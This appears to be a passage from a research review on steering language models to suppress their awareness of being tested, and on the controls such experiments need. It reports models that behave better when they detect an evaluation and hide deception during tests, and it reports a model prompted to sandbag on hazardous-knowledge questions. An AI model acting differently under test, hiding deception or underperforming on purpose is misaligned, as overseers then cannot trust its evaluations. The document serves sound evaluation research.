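Steering gave clearer results. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the evaluator side of the direction and rated their answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At the most effective layers, the average rating rose by about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B often returned empty answers. Steering towards the real-user side didn't consistently lower the ratings, because they were already close to zero. These experiments show that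 the direction can make a model talk about tests, but they give little evidence about suppression. Since the pairs contain the word "evaluator", the vector might just encourage the model to use such words.

### A model whose untested behaviour is known

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised a test, so there is no correct answer to compare a steered model with. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, solved this by training a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) when it was under evaluation but not when it was deployed. They also taught it that a certain cue always means a test. If steering successfully suppresses the model's awareness of being tested, the model should leave out type hints even when the cue is present.

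Hua and colleagues built their steering vector from the original model, before it had learned anything about type hints, so the vector can't simply have been fitted to the new habit of using them. They used the 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues later adopted. Adding the vector made the model use fewer type hints despite the cue, so it acted more as if it were deployed.

This is better evidence than a change in an ordinary model, because the researchers could predict the right change. It also suggests that a direction can survive further training. Heidari and colleagues found that directions from three later training stages of the Olmo models were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), while directions from the base models were less similar to them (0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger). A direction from an instruction-tuned model may therefore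 transfer more reliably than one from a base model.

A trained habit of this kind may be easier to suppress than awareness that arises on its own. The model learned a simple link between tests and one visible, harmless behaviour, writing type hints. In an ordinary model, recognising a test might affect many choices through different parts of the network. The experiment also measured behaviour. As with deception, steering doesn't stop a new probe from reading the concept at the edited layer.

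### Suppressing awareness in commercial models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness during automated audits. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), but had limited effects on other evaluations. If the edit worked as intended, the unedited model's results made it look somewhat safer than it would be in real use.

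Anthropic offers another explanation. The model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it may also do this when a real user makes a suspicious request. Inhibiting the representation would then remove a defence that works in deployment, and the edited model would look more dangerous than the unedited model is in deployment. In the terms used for erasers, this would be proxy-specific erasure, because the edit would remove general suspicion along with test recognition.

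The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this explanation shouldn't be very hard to test. One could check whether the representation is active during real attempts at misuse. If it is, and inhibiting it on those requests also makes the model more cooperative, then the increase in the audits doesn't show that the model behaves better because it is being tested.

The blog post also reports that steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on unspoken awareness. This makes the behavioural result harder to interpret, because cooperation with misuse increased even though much of the awareness may have remained. The edit may have removed the part of the awareness that affects behaviour, or it may have disturbed something else.

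Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, in which suppressing awareness of being tested increased deception more than it had in earlier models. This could mean that the newer model hides more deception during tests, or that the edited direction overlaps more with the model's representations of honesty. A simple first check would be to compare the edited direction with directions for deception. If they overlap, researchers could remove the overlapping part from the steering vector and see whether deception still increases.

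In its analysis of model internals, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses natural language autoencoders to read activations and reports no suppression experiment. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. Nobody mentioned graders, but the autoencoders' descriptions of the activations included "reward-model scoring example". The model behaved well, repeatedly directing the user to friends and a therapist.

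In other transcripts, the model seemed to think someone was testing whether it would refuse a request, but complied anyway. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't always improve behaviour, and a researcher can't assume that successfully suppressing this awareness will make a model behave worse. These cases mostly came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

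### What else could change the behaviour

Steering experiments usually compare the chosen direction with random ones. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction separating testing from deployment. This lowered the model's AUC for recognising tests in transcripts by up to 0.123 and raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Matched random vectors had none of these effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

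However, steering towards "deployment" made the model refuse more harmful requests, and steering towards "evaluation" made it refuse fewer. We would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. The result also doesn't match what Nayan and colleagues found when they told models about their situation. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with the original prompts, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

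If the vector represented the presence of a grader, steering towards "evaluation" should have made the model more cautious. It might instead represent whether a situation is artificial, and the model could then comply more because it treats the request as harmless. Some models complied up to 30 points more when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. The framing results are averages and the steering result comes from one model, so this is only a possible explanation. But a vector can pass a random-direction control and still represent something other than what its labels suggest.

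Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy by steering with their probes for evaluation awareness or with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features.

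| Intervention | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probes | less than 5% |
| Best autoencoder feature | 25% |
| Feature for Japanese emoticons, chosen as a control | 21.8% |
| A sentence in the prompt suggesting deployment | 83% |

The emoticon feature worked almost as well as the best relevant one. Most of the other effective features were related to deception, tests or answering multiple-choice questions, so the relevant features had some advantage. But without the emoticon feature, the 25% would have looked like much stronger evidence that awareness of the test was responsible. Several meaningful but unrelated features make a better control than random directions alone. Steering also achieved less than a third of the 83% accuracy that a successful intervention could have recovered.

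Another useful control is to apply the same edit to real users' requests. If the model already treats these as real, removing its awareness of tests should change nothing, and any change in its answers is a side effect. Steering adds the same vector to every input, so it can push ordinary requests further towards "deployment" than they would naturally be. Setting the component along the direction to its average value on real requests would avoid this.

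The type-hint experiment had a known answer to check against, and developers can get something close to one here. They have records of how their models respond to real requests, so they can write tests that closely match those requests and compare the edited model's answers in the tests with the unedited model's answers to real users. If suppression works, the edited model's rate of misbehaviour should move towards the rate in real use, whether that is higher or lower than the unedited model's rate in tests. If it moved past the rate in real use, that would suggest the edit had disturbed something else, even if the accuracy of every probe for evaluation awareness had fallen to chance.
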